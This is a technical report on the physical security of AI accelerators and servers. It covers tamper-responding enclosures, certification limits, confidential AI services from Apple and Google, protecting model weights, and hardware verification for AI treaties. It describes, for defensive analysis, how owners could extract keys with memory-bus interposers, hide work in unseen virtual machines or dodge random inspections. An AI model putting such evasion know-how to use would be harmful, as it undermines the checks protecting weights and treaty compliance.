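Defences inside an accelerator do not protect the rest of the server, such as the memory bus, where TEE.fail recorded traffic. An enclosure around the whole machine could keep interposers, probes and lasers away from every chip. Banks already use small enclosures of this kind to protect encryption keys in machines that their own staff could open. IBM's cryptographic coprocessors are among the best-documented examples, and independent laboratories have tested them. But these cards produce little heat, and their owners replace them instead of repairing them, so the design does not transfer easily to AI servers.

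### Resistant, evident and responding casings

A tamper-resistant casing is hard to get into, like a safe or a circuit board set in epoxy. A tamper-evident casing shows signs of entry afterwards, such as a broken seal. A tamper-responding casing has sensors that detect entry as it happens and trigger a reaction, usually erasing the secrets inside. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch et al., 2021) treats these as separate functions that one product can combine.

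A tamper-resistant casing only delays a cluster's owner, who may have years to work on the hardware. A tamper-evident casing helps only if somebody else inspects it, since the owner will not report its own attack. A tamper-responding casing works without an inspector, but its sensors need constant power, and a false alarm can destroy data or hardware.

### How IBM's coprocessors respond

The IBM 4770 is an expansion card that stores keys and performs encryption for a server. A tamper-detecting envelope surrounds its electronics. Such envelopes typically contain a fine mesh of conductive tracks, and a circuit continuously measures the mesh's electrical properties. A drill that cuts a track or connects two of them changes the measurement.

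IBM (2023) distinguishes two kinds of tamper event in its security policy for the card. A "hard" event occurs if something penetrates the mesh, the voltage is much too high, or the temperature or its rate of change is far outside the normal range. The card then clears a small battery-backed memory in less than a millisecond. Its start-up code cannot finish without the secrets in that memory, so the card never works again. A "soft" event is a smaller deviation in voltage or temperature. The card keeps its secrets and stays in reset until conditions return to normal.

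The card stops working below 0°C or above 83°C, but it doesn't destroy its keys until the temperature falls below about −38°C or rises above about 90°C. The −38°C limit probably guards against attackers who chill the memory to preserve its contents.

The battery powers the sensors while the card is unplugged or in transit. If its voltage falls too low, that also counts as a hard event, because the card could no longer detect an intrusion. An owner who forgets to replace the battery therefore loses the use of the card.

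The card can respond so quickly because it has little to erase. It stores its device private key in flash memory only in encrypted form. An H100 has 80 GB of plaintext in HBM. Overwriting all of it at the full memory speed of about 3.35 TB/s would take about 24 milliseconds, during which the accelerator would need power and working circuits. If the power were switched off instead, the data would fade only gradually. If the HBM were encrypted, the accelerator would only have to erase a key.

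### The physical levels of FIPS 140-3

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules. Accredited laboratories test products against it, and NIST, the US standards institute, issues the certificates. The standard has four levels of physical security. The table gives the main requirements for a module made of several chips.

| Level | Physical requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade components |
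| 2 | Visible evidence of tampering, such as a broken seal |
| 3 | A strong casing, and erasure of keys when somebody opens a cover or door |
| 4 | Detection of penetration from any direction, and protection against abnormal temperatures, abnormal voltages and induced faults |

The step from Level 3 to Level 4 is the most important one for a suspicious customer. Staat and colleagues compare a key-storage module that Amazon uses in its cloud, certified at Level 3, with IBM's 4767 card, certified at Level 4. Amazon's module has a hard metal case with a removable cover and a switch that triggers erasure. IBM's card has a mesh as well as temperature and voltage sensors. IBM once sold its older 4758 card at both levels, and the Level 3 version relied mainly on a contact under the cover. An attacker could avoid that contact, but not a complete mesh, by drilling through the side of the casing.

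Even Level 4 certification does not cover some of the attacks most relevant to accelerators. NIST's *Certificate #4558* (2023) gives the IBM 4770 an overall rating of Level 4 under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, but marks "Mitigation of Other Attacks", a category that includes power analysis, as not applicable. In its policy for the similar 4769 card, IBM (2023) states that the module has no mechanisms against such attacks. The certificates therefore provide no evidence about whether the cards leak their keys. FIPS 140-3 introduced a separate section on non-invasive attacks, but NIST had not approved any tests for it when the standard took effect.

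### Scoring an attack under Common Criteria

Under Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, evaluators instead try to attack the product and score the effort each successful attack takes, giving points for time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access to it and equipment. In the general version of the method, 10–13 points corresponds to an "enhanced-basic" attacker, 14–19 to a "moderate" one and 20–24 to a "high" one. A product rated as resistant to high attack potential must withstand every attack that scores 24 or less. Smartcard evaluators use a variant with separate scores for finding an attack and repeating it.

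The scores below use TEE.fail as an example and compare two attackers who both own the server. The first has to develop the method, while the second follows the published paper. The scores are unofficial, and the times and numbers of experts are assumptions.

| Factor | Developing the attack | Points | Repeating the attack | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Six months | 17 | One month | 4 |
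| Expertise | Experts in several fields | 8 | One expert | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public | 0 | Public | 0 |
| Access | Unlimited | 0 | Unlimited | 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised | 4 | Specialised | 4 |
| Total | | 29 | | 14 |

On these assumptions, even a "high" attacker could not have carried out the attack before it was published, but a "moderate" attacker could do so afterward on the same hardware. A certificate therefore becomes less informative as attackers learn more.

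The access score matters just as much for a training cluster. Difficult access adds ten points, which would raise the second total from 14 to 24. A data centre's guards can make access difficult for an outsider but not for the owner, who employs them.

### What a certificate leaves out

IBM's 4758 card was the first product to reach Level 4 under the original FIPS 140-1, according to Tech Monitor. In 2001, Mike Bond and Richard Clayton at Cambridge showed how to extract keys from it without opening it. They misused legitimate commands in the card's banking software, then searched for the remaining key material with a circuit board costing about $1,000. The certificate covered the hardware and the basic start-up code, but not the banking software.

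Evaluators can also miss physical flaws. In 2024, Thomas Roche of the French company NinjaLab recovered signing keys from YubiKey login tokens by measuring their electromagnetic emissions for a few minutes. The flaw was in a cryptographic library for Infineon security chips and had gone unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest level.

Certificates also apply only to particular versions, and they expire. NIST's record for the IBM 4770 lists exact hardware and firmware versions and an expiry date of 21 September 2026. IBM warns that the validation doesn't cover any other firmware. NIST's *Certificate #4079*, for the 4769, has already moved to the historical list because it expired, not because anyone broke the card. Accelerator makers update their firmware and drivers often, so a certificate for an accelerator could soon cover only outdated software.

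### Accelerators, Caliptra and OpenTitan

No AI training accelerator appears to hold a FIPS Level 4 certificate, or a Common Criteria certificate for resistance to high attack potential. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, counted four devices with Level 4 certificates, all made by IBM or Private Machines, a small company. A Level 1 or 2 certificate for an accelerator's cryptographic block would be easier to get, but those levels require at most that tampering leave evidence.

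Chip makers can now start from open designs for a root of trust, which outsiders can inspect before anyone manufactures the chip. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded one such project, Caliptra, for data-centre chips. Its circuits randomise secret values during signing to make power analysis harder. OpenTitan, a project of Google, the non-profit lowRISC and others, masks its AES circuit for the same reason. It also runs two copies of its processor in step, so that a fault in one causes a mismatch. The resulting alarm can wipe secrets and reset the chip.

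These defences address the right attacks, but a published design doesn't show how well a finished chip would resist them. Leakage also depends on the chip's layout and power supply, and each manufacturer has to add the analogue circuits that voltage and clock sensors need. Someone would therefore have to test the accelerator itself. Even then, a well-protected root of trust would protect the attestation key but not plaintext in HBM or on the circuit board, which would need other defences.

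### Why a card-sized enclosure does not scale

IBM's figures put the 4769's maximum power at 23.4 watts (20.13 on one supply and 3.31 on another). Petrie and Aarne put a B200 at up to 1,200 watts, about 51 times as much. The 72 accelerators in an NVL72 rack of that generation can draw 86.4 kilowatts, not counting the CPUs and switches.

The heat has to get through the enclosure. If a layer has thickness t, area A and thermal conductivity k, the temperature difference across it at power P is

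ΔT = Pt/(kA)

If an IBM card spreads its heat over 400 cm² of a mesh layer 1 mm thick that conducts heat like ordinary plastic (k = 0.3 W/m·K), the layer makes the card about 2°C hotter. A B200 gives off its heat through roughly 16 cm² of silicon. The same layer between the chip and its cooler would require a temperature difference of 2,500°C, and the chip would fail long before reaching it. Keeping the difference to 10°C would limit the layer's thickness to 4 micrometres, or 40 micrometres if it conducted heat ten times as well.

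The alternative is to put the cooler inside the enclosure and let air or liquid pass through the wall. Removing 86.4 kilowatts with a coolant that warms by 10°C takes about 2 litres of water or 7 cubic metres of air per second. Openings large enough for that much air would also admit tools. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing the air through metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path into the enclosure. For liquid cooling, they suggest a closed loop inside the enclosure that transfers heat out through the wall without any coolant crossing it.

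The company Private Machines has shown that an enclosure can hold a complete server. NIST's *Certificate #3932* (2021) describes its ENFORCER R1 as a Level 4 enclosure that immediately erases its secrets when somebody tampers with it. HashiCorp's partner page, *Private Machines*, promotes a related model as the first "cloud-ready server" certified at that level. However, the hardware versions on the certificate appear to be compact motherboards whose processors draw roughly 100 watts at most. The ENFORCER is a good precedent for protecting a key server, but it provides little evidence that the method would work for eight accelerators drawing almost 10 kilowatts. A successor, the R2, was awaiting review under FIPS 140-3 in September 2025, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* (2025).

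### Choosing where to draw the boundary

Anything inside the boundary can handle plaintext, and all data that crosses it must be encrypted. A larger boundary therefore leaves less traffic to encrypt, but puts more parts and people inside.

| Boundary | What crosses it | Cooling | Repairs | If a false alarm erases the keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip package | All links to the CPU and other accelerators, power | Through a very thin layer | Replace the package or its board | One accelerator stops |
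| Board or server | Links to other boards or servers, power, air or coolant | Through protected openings or a heat exchanger | Replace the sealed unit | One to eight accelerators stop |
| Rack | Scale-out network, power, coolant | Heat exchanger or protected pipes | Use spares inside, or open under supervision | 72 accelerators stop |
| Room | Network, power, coolant, staff | Ordinary | Staff work inside under observation | Every job in the room stops |
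| Building | Outside network, power, water, staff, deliveries | Ordinary | Ordinary | The whole cluster stops |

An enclosure around the whole rack fits the communication pattern of training well. Accelerators and switches inside it could handle gradients in plaintext, as in the HETEE chassis, which would avoid part of the slowdown that Asad and Grunseid measured. An attacker would also have to get through the enclosure to install interposers on the CPUs' memory. But an intruder who defeated the enclosure would reach 72 accelerators at once.

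The need for repairs is the main argument against large sealed enclosures. If 5% of accelerators fail each year, an accelerator sealed on its own has a 95% chance of lasting the year, a server with eight has a 66% chance of avoiding any failure, and a rack with 72 has a 2.5% chance. Petrie and Aarne suggest sealing spare accelerators inside. They expect this to be easier in an NVL72, where all accelerators connect through central switches, than in Google's TPU networks, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between others. At a 5% annual failure rate, about 16 of the 72 would fail within five years, so spares would add considerably to the cost.

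Opening the rack for repairs is cheaper but creates a security problem. The operator would have to erase the keys, open the rack, replace the part, close the rack and have it attested again. If the operator is the suspected attacker, somebody else has to watch and confirm that nobody added a device. IBM's cards avoid this problem because they have no maintenance mode.

How much damage false alarms do depends on what the alarm does. Suppose each enclosure has a 1% chance of a false alarm per year. A cluster of about 10,000 individually sealed accelerators would have about 100 false alarms a year, each stopping one accelerator. If the accelerators were instead sealed in 139 racks of 72, the cluster would have about 1.4 false alarms a year, each stopping a whole rack. About the same number of accelerators stop either way, but the sealed racks interrupt the training run far less often. This advantage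 would disappear if a rack's fans, pumps and connectors caused many more false alarms than a single sealed accelerator does.

If an alarm only erases keys, the owner can have the hardware inspected and use it again. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes an optional response that also disables the chip permanently by blowing many microscopic fuses. At $30,000 per accelerator, 100 false alarms a year would cost $3 million. Permanent destruction makes sense for enforcing limits on how someone uses a chip, as in treaty verification, but a developer who only wants to protect a model does not need it.

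Automatic erasure is impractical for a room or building because staff enter every day, so protection depends on guards, seals and cameras. Data centres already have cameras, but a developer who distrusts the owner needs recordings that the owner cannot replace. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) reports that the cameras nuclear inspectors use meet this need but are not commercially available. The best commercial camera it identifies has a security chip and digital certificates, but its documentation does not show whether the camera also records the time and place in each image. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that there are limits to how thoroughly inspectors can examine a site.

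### Enclosures that form their own key

A battery-backed mesh protects a secret stored inside it. Newer designs use the enclosure itself as a physically unclonable function (PUF). *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) describes meshes that form a key at each start-up from small differences in capacitance between their electrodes. This key decrypts the device's other keys. Drilling through the mesh changes the capacitances, so the device can no longer calculate the right key. The enclosure protects the data without a battery, even when the power is off.

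The circuit has to produce exactly the same key every time, even though temperature and age also change the capacitances. It therefore rounds each measurement. If the rounding steps are 10 units wide and the original value lies in the middle of one, a change of up to 5 units does not affect the key, whether it comes from drift or from an attacker. Wider steps make the device more reliable but less sensitive to tampering.

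Vincent Immler and colleagues built 115 covers of this type from ordinary flexible circuit board and ran physical attacks and environmental tests on them. The researchers aimed for protection comparable to Level 3, so even this fairly mature prototype protects less well than IBM's cards. It also covers only part of a circuit board, not a rack.

Petrie and Aarne point out two further limits. Deriving the key can take seconds, which is too slow to stop an attack on a running machine, so the enclosure still needs active sensors while the machine is on. Like the key from a PUF inside a chip, this key is also exposed to needles and lasers while the device uses it, unless the enclosure blocks access to the wires and registers.

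### Detecting intruders by radio

Radio sensing could protect a whole server without wrapping it in a mesh. Staat and colleagues place two antennas inside a metal case and measure how strongly signals between 2 and 9 GHz travel from one to the other. The waves reflect off everything in the case, so opening the lid or inserting an object changes the measurement. If a is the original signal strength at one frequency and b is the new one, their measure of change is equivalent to

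d = (a − b)²/(a² + b²)

A drop from 1 to 0.9 gives 0.006, and a drop from 1 to 0.5 gives 0.2. The system averages d over all frequencies and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold.

The team used a robot to insert needles through holes in the lid. In an empty box, the system detected a needle 0.1 mm thick at a depth of 16 mm. A working server was harder to protect because its fans and changing temperature also affected the signal. The team first recorded the signal during normal use and discarded the 30% of frequencies that varied most. Over the next ten days, the system detected most insertions of a 1 mm thick needle to a depth of 40 mm, although normal and tampered readings still overlapped at times.

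That result applies only to the part of the server that the antennas covered well, which contained 117 of the 170 usable holes. Covering the rest would require more antennas. In the empty box, a needle had little effect until it was about 10 mm deep, because the signal is weak near metal walls. The underside of the server's motherboard would probably be exposed for the same reason. The sensors also need a battery, because an attacker could tamper with them while the power is off.

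Engineers can add the antennas to existing data-centre servers. Radio chips costing less than $5 each also worked, though less accurately. After a repair, the system can record a new reference measurement, whereas a cut mesh is useless. But if the operator makes that recording, they could install an interposer first, so that the system treats it as normal.

Using such a wide range of frequencies can also conflict with radio regulations. In *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025) tested narrower signals in a desktop computer by inserting a 0.3 mm needle at 250 positions. The system detected every insertion with 7 GHz of bandwidth but missed 77.2% of them with 20 MHz. The team set the detection threshold so that none of its untampered measurements caused a false alarm, but a longer test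 could produce some.

They then used a panel with 64 small reflectors, each with two settings, to change how the waves travel inside the case. At the same frequency and a bandwidth of 20 MHz, the system missed between 36% and 70% of the insertions when the settings were random. The panel also makes the system harder to deceive. An attacker who had copied the case could otherwise calculate the expected signal and transmit a false one, but would not know which of the 2⁶⁴ possible combinations of settings the panel was using.

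Neither team tested a server with AI accelerators, and no prototype of a tamper-responding enclosure for such a server appears to be public. A liquid-cooled rack contains moving coolant and far more metal than a desktop computer, so both blind spots and false alarms could be worse. Petrie and Aarne also judge that states can probably defeat today's best enclosures, and that the cost of doing so per device is hard to estimate.

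## How deployed services and verification proposals handle physical access

How much physical protection a server needs depends on who owns it and whom its user distrusts. A cloud customer mainly fears the operator's software and staff. A developer guarding a model's weights fears insiders and states, but can choose the building and the guards. An inspector checking whether a country is complying with an AI treaty suspects the owner of the chips, who also controls the building. Companies already run services for the first situation and have published designs for the second, but systems for the third exist only as proposals.

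| | Cloud customer | Developer guarding weights | Treaty inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the hardware | The cloud operator | The developer, or an operator it has chosen | The suspected party |
| Main attacker | A rogue administrator, or an intruder with the same access | Insiders and states | The owner, perhaps with help from a chip maker |
| Likely time with the hardware | Minutes to days | Days to months | Years |
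| What the attacker wants | Users' data | A copy of the weights | To hide forbidden computing |
| Machines the attacker must defeat | The one handling the right user's data | Often just one | Enough to do the forbidden work |
| Do the owner's guards help? | Yes | Yes | No |

### Protecting users' requests from the operator

When an AI request is too demanding for a phone, Apple sends it to servers built with its own chips. *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's description of the system, includes in its threat model a sophisticated attacker with physical access to a server, who may be able to extract data while the server is processing it. Intel and AMD exclude such attackers from their threat models. Apple tries to make attacks on many servers expensive and easy to notice, and attacks on a few servers useless for targeting a particular person, but it doesn't claim that its chips will always withstand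 physical attacks.

Before sealing each server, Apple photographs its components at high resolution, then activates a tamper switch. When the server reaches the data centre, several Apple teams check it against independent records while an outside observer watches. Apple then issues a certificate for the server's keys, and users' devices send data only to servers that have one. These checks should catch an interposer installed in the factory or during delivery. They provide less protection afterwards, because a switch is easier to avoid than a mesh covering the whole casing.

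Each server's security processor generates a new random key to encrypt the data volume at every restart and never stores it. A thief who unplugs a server therefore cannot read the data that earlier requests left on the volume. This encryption does not protect requests in a running server's memory.

Apple also makes it hard to steer a particular person's request to a compromised server. A relay run by another company hides the user's IP address, and a single-use credential shows that the request is legitimate without identifying the sender. The device encrypts the request so that only a small group of servers can decrypt it, and the load balancer picks this group without access to the user's identity.

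Suppose there are 10,000 servers, and 50 of them can decrypt each request. An attacker who controls one server can decrypt at most 0.5% of all requests. A person who sends 200 requests still has a 63% chance that at least one is exposed, but the attacker cannot choose that person in advance.

Google uses similar methods to run its Gemini models on its own TPUs. According to Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), relays hide users' addresses, anonymous tokens replace their identities, and the system discards their data at the end of a session. The servers attest one another before exchanging data. Against physical attack, Google relies on memory encryption and restricted access to its data centres. Google says its TPU platform offers protection "comparable to a typical TEE".

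Google hired the security company NCC Group to review Private AI Compute. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) reports that users get strong protection from malicious insiders, but not from Google as a whole. The central program that approves servers could issue a false authorisation to altered software, and Google designs the TPUs that process the data in plaintext. The reviewers knew of no commercially reasonable way to remove Google's power to bypass the protections.

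The reviewers spent 100 person-days on the review, but they worked remotely and left out the AMD confidential-computing platform, so it provides almost no evidence about interposers or other physical attacks. They found a timing leak in the relay that might identify users under particular conditions, and rated it hard to exploit. Google replied that traffic from many users hides the signal.

Apple faces the same objection that it vouches for itself, since it makes the chips, certifies them and runs the service. The outside observer and published software make cheating harder to hide. Apple also pays researchers who find flaws. AppleInsider's *Apple offers Private Cloud Compute up for a security probe* reports that rewards start at $50,000 and that the categories include physical access. However, the research environment Apple announced at launch simulates a server on a Mac, so researchers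 cannot use it to test the real casing or memory bus.

### Running the service on another company's machines

In June 2026, Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud, where another company owns the hardware. The new servers use Intel CPUs with TDX, NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs and Google's Titan security chip (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026, *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*). Apple states in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that it does not rely on confidential computing alone to stop attackers with privileged access outside the virtual machine. It treats the host's firmware and operating system as part of the trusted computing base and publishes them for inspection too.

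Apple adds two protections against tampered hardware. It keeps a ledger of every Google Cloud machine in the service. Apple can add entries, but nobody can change past ones without being noticed. For components that could leak user data, it also requires attestation from at least two roots of trust made by independent companies.

These measures would probably stop an attacker who had only a stolen Intel key, like the one TEE.fail extracted. The attacker's machine would be missing from the ledger and would lack the second root's signature. The measures would help much less if Google were the attacker, because Google controls the Titan chip and the ledger would list the server Google was tampering with. Apple would then depend on the Intel and NVIDIA hardware, and on Google's staff refusing to take part or reporting the attack.

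Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview, so the June announcement is not evidence that all of them were working at launch.

Customers who rent confidential GPUs directly usually have fewer checks of this kind. They can attest the software and the chips, but they have to trust the provider's physical security. Amazon's alternative, the Nitro system, is designed to give Amazon's own operators no access to customers' data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) notes that such restrictions are hard for outsiders to verify, although a third party reviewed Amazon's. Restrictions on administrators' logins also do not prevent someone from opening the server.

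### Tying attestation to a known data centre

An ordinary attestation report does not show where a chip is, so the bus attacks of 2025 left services that accept any genuine chip open to impostors. Flashbots, a blockchain infrastructure company, argues that users must include the hosting provider in their threat model but often cannot confirm which provider it is.

*Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes Data Center Execution Assurance, which combines the chip maker's attestation with evidence from the provider's Trusted Platform Module (TPM). A TPM is a security chip that records what software a machine starts. Cloud providers usually give each virtual machine a virtual TPM, which signs reports with a key that the provider certifies.

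When a confidential virtual machine starts, the CPU and the virtual TPM each measure some of the same software. A verifier requests a report from each, checks the signatures and compares the overlapping measurements. An attacker with a stolen Intel key can forge the CPU report but not the TPM report. The reports must also be tied to the same machine. Otherwise, the attacker could rent an ordinary server from the same provider and combine its genuine TPM report with a forged CPU report.

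Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* describes this as combining a root of trust from the chip maker with one from the data centre's operator. Intel's ownership statements serve a similar purpose but name the platform's owner instead of relying on a TPM report.

The verifier now has to trust that the provider keeps its TPM keys secret, certifies only machines in its own buildings, and guards those buildings well. The evidence can also be hard to check independently. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* criticises Microsoft's Azure attestation service as a proprietary system whose signature users have to take on trust. Flashbots' own verification software can now check that a machine comes from Google Cloud.

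Flashbots' *Cloud Runtime Assurance & TEE Attestations* (2025) also considers estimating a machine's location. One way is to measure how quickly it answers a challenge. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if the answer arrives after t milliseconds, the machine can be at most

d = 200 × t/2 km

away. An answer within 2 milliseconds therefore puts it within 200 km. This could expose a false claim about the country, but an attacker could rent a room near the real data centre.

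Like other limits on which machines a verifier accepts, location checks exclude impostors but do not protect a customer who suspects the provider itself.

### Guarding weights from insiders and states

A developer protecting its own weights can make better use of guarded buildings, because the guards are on its side. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, sets out five security levels. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the top two, SL4 and SL5, are for models with dangerous capabilities. They are meant to withstand theft by attackers ranging from leading hacking organisations and state-sponsored groups to the most capable states.

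For these levels, RAND strongly recommends confidential computing where it is available, and sets three conditions. Current hardware does not fully meet them.

| RAND's condition | How far current hardware meets it |
|---|---|
| The TEE protects against physical attacks | Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks, and NVIDIA excludes "sophisticated" ones |
| The key that encrypts the weights is generated and stored inside the TEE | Possible, but researchers have extracted keys from CPU TEEs through the memory bus |
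| The code in the TEE is fixed in advance, audited and signed | Possible, but a stolen attestation key lets an attacker fake the check |

The second condition affects where the developer keeps its key server. Pattern Labs, an AI security company, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compare three options. A cloud provider's key service is the most convenient, but an intruder who takes over the developer's administrator account can change the service's rules and decrypt the weights. A server the developer runs itself avoids this risk but must communicate over an outside network. A key service inside the TEE that runs the model is the hardest to build, but it is in effect the option RAND requires. For especially risky models, the developer can also keep the key service offline except when a machine needs to load the weights.

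These measures work well against an insider who has a password but no access to the hardware. The paper is weaker on physical attacks, which it lists among the "systemic" risks (those inherent in the components). It advises developers to watch for newly published flaws and install patches quickly, and for SL5 it repeats RAND's recommendation to employ experts who look for unknown flaws. But Intel has said that no microcode update can fix the memory encryption that TEE.fail exploits, so finding that flaw early would not have fixed it.

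A developer would therefore need to combine the TEE with guards, inspected hardware and enclosures. Apple's photographs and sealed casings could also be useful for a training cluster, but its other methods are less suitable. A training job has to survive restarts after a machine fails, so the key to its checkpoints must exist outside that machine. Spreading requests over many servers protects individual users but not the weights, because every server may need a full copy of the model.

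Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that for RAND's SL4 and SL5, developers may want to keep the weights confidential from the start of training, even from their own staff. They could train inside a TEE, or they could harden an ordinary cluster as well as possible and destroy the unencrypted weights when training ends. The second option is feasible now but leaves the weights exposed throughout training.

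### Whether developers train frontier models this way

None of the companies' documents described here reports training a frontier model with confidential computing from end to end. Apple and Google describe services that run trained models. The paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic presents a design rather than a system in use, and it leaves training and the connections between accelerators out of scope.

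This doesn't prove that nobody has done it, since developers publish little about how they secure their clusters. But the hardware's limits make it unlikely that anyone has. NVIDIA's working modes protect at most eight accelerators in one virtual machine, and its confidential mode does not support the direct network transfers that large clusters normally use. A developer could work around these limits, but would have to accept slow connections between servers or write much of the protection itself.

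Parts of a training run are easier to protect than the whole run. For example, a company could use a single protected server to adapt a finished model to private data, or keep its checkpoint keys in a TEE while training on ordinary accelerators. Neither would protect the whole run, but a claim that a company "trains with confidential computing" could refer to either.

### Proposals for inspecting a suspected owner's chips

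Governments might one day agree to limit the training of powerful models, and each would want evidence that the others were complying. An inspector could collect reports from the chips showing what they had computed. Unlike a cloud customer, the inspector wants information that the chips' owner may prefer to hide, so the owner has a reason to attack the chips.

The 2025 proposal *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (FlexHEG) would add a processor to each accelerator to monitor its use and enforce agreed rules. A tamper-protecting enclosure would surround both, and the processor's design would be open so that all sides could check it. The proposal depends on the enclosure keeping out the chip's owner, or at least disabling the chip before the owner gets control. This is the most demanding assumption of the three proposals considered here, because the protection has to work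 on every accelerator for years without anyone guarding it.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) covers a wider range of methods, in which a chip could report how much computing a training run used, how the cluster was connected, or where it was. Such a report can be trusted only if the chip's owner cannot forge it or feed the chip false information. The paper leaves open questions about how to build these mechanisms.

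In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose verification that relies less on the accelerators themselves. One of their schemes would install separate, narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centres. It would also create a mutually verified data centre, which both sides have checked, to run computations without revealing secrets to either side. They assume that every verification tool is imperfect and that governments will have to combine several.

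They also make the task deliberately difficult by assuming that a country can train large models across many small data centres, that better algorithms will reduce the computing required, and that a treaty might have to cover even secret government uses. On these assumptions, they judge that governments could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after about five years of serious effort. This is an expert judgement about technology nobody has yet built at this scale.

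### How inspection and redundancy could compensate

Gloria Z (2026) explains in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* how an inspector could check computations without trusting the machines that performed them. The essay came out of a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, and gives the author's own view.

The owner declares every job and publishes a cryptographic hash that commits it to the details. The data centre's encrypted traffic passes through a gateway, and the inspector picks some of it at random. The owner must show that the chosen data belongs to a declared job. A confidential virtual machine then repeats the computation and checks that the result matches. If it does this in a mutually verified data centre, a key stolen from one of the owner's accelerators no longer helps the owner fake the result. Both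 sides then have to protect the gateway and one small site instead of thousands of accelerators.

The declarations would also have to match power use and network traffic, which follow different patterns in training and in ordinary use of a model. An inspector can also test whether declared weights are in an accelerator's memory by demanding a quick calculation that uses them. An H100 can read 1 GB from HBM in about 0.3 milliseconds, while fetching it from the CPU's memory over PCIe would take at least 15 milliseconds. The inspector's equipment would have to be in the building to measure this difference, because delays on a long-distance connection would hide it.

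Random inspections work best against large violations. Suppose inspectors open 50 of a cluster's 1,250 servers and recognise any altered server they see.

| Altered servers | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 125 (10%) | 99.5% |
| 13 (about 1%) | 41% |
| 1 | 4% |

A treaty inspector has an easier task than a developer guarding weights. An owner who wants to hide a tenth of a cluster has to alter many machines, and inspectors will probably find at least one of them, but a thief who wants the weights may need to alter only one, which inspectors will probably miss. Hardware too weak to keep a model secret could therefore still be good enough to detect a large undeclared training run.

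### How an owner with years of access could defeat it

The first argument against relying on such hardware is that an owner can wait for better methods and then repeat a successful attack across the cluster. Gloria Z calls extracting keys through the memory bus relatively "low-hanging fruit" for a state, and Petrie and Aarne have similar doubts about enclosures.

Inspection is poor at detecting key theft that has already happened. An owner could attach an interposer, extract a key and remove the device before inspectors arrive, and they would find an ordinary server. Seals or an enclosure might show that somebody had opened the server, but only if the owner could not restore them. The owner could later use the key to sign reports for undeclared work on a different machine.

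The owner may not even need a physical attack. As Gloria Z points out, attestation describes one virtual machine and not everything else on the same chip or in the same building. The hypervisor could run a second virtual machine that the inspector never sees. An inspector would have to account for the cluster's total computing, and small errors can be important. If 10,000 GPUs each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and the owner hides 1% of this, the hidden work reaches 10²⁴ operations in

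10²⁴/(0.01 × 10,000 × 10¹⁵) = 10⁷ seconds

or about 116 days. Gloria Z uses 10²⁴ because it is the strict limit in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Power meters would have to be accurate enough to notice a 1% discrepancy among normal variations, and the owner could reduce the share further and wait longer.

A state might also be able to pressure a chip maker. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA certify the keys in their own chips, so anyone who controlled their certification systems could produce valid reports without attacking any hardware. Gloria Z considers this dependence the biggest unsolved problem, and thinks many of the physical and side-channel weaknesses can be fixed with time. That optimism is easier to justify for future chips than for those already in data centres. A government is unlikely to accept a report guaranteed only by a company in the rival country.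 Requiring signatures from companies in both countries, much as Apple uses two roots of trust, would help, but an owner could still try to extract both keys.

The two sides of this argument are partly about different tasks. Repeated computation, power measurements and inspections could plausibly show that an owner is not using a large part of a known cluster for undeclared training. They provide much weaker evidence that no chip has leaked a secret, or that the owner has no other cluster. RAND's levels do not settle the argument, because they describe how an organisation should defend weights it wants to keep, and a treaty inspector cannot assume that the organisation wants the defence to work.

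The mutually verified data centre has a smaller version of the same problem, since one side has to supply the chips. The two sides could buy twice as many chips as they need and let the inspectors choose half at random to take apart. If the supplier had altered k chips, the chance that all of them would avoid inspection is about 1/2ᵏ, which is 50% for one chip and less than 1% for seven. The inspectors would also need to know what an unaltered chip looks like, which is why the proposals for treaty verification emphasise open hardware designs so strongly.
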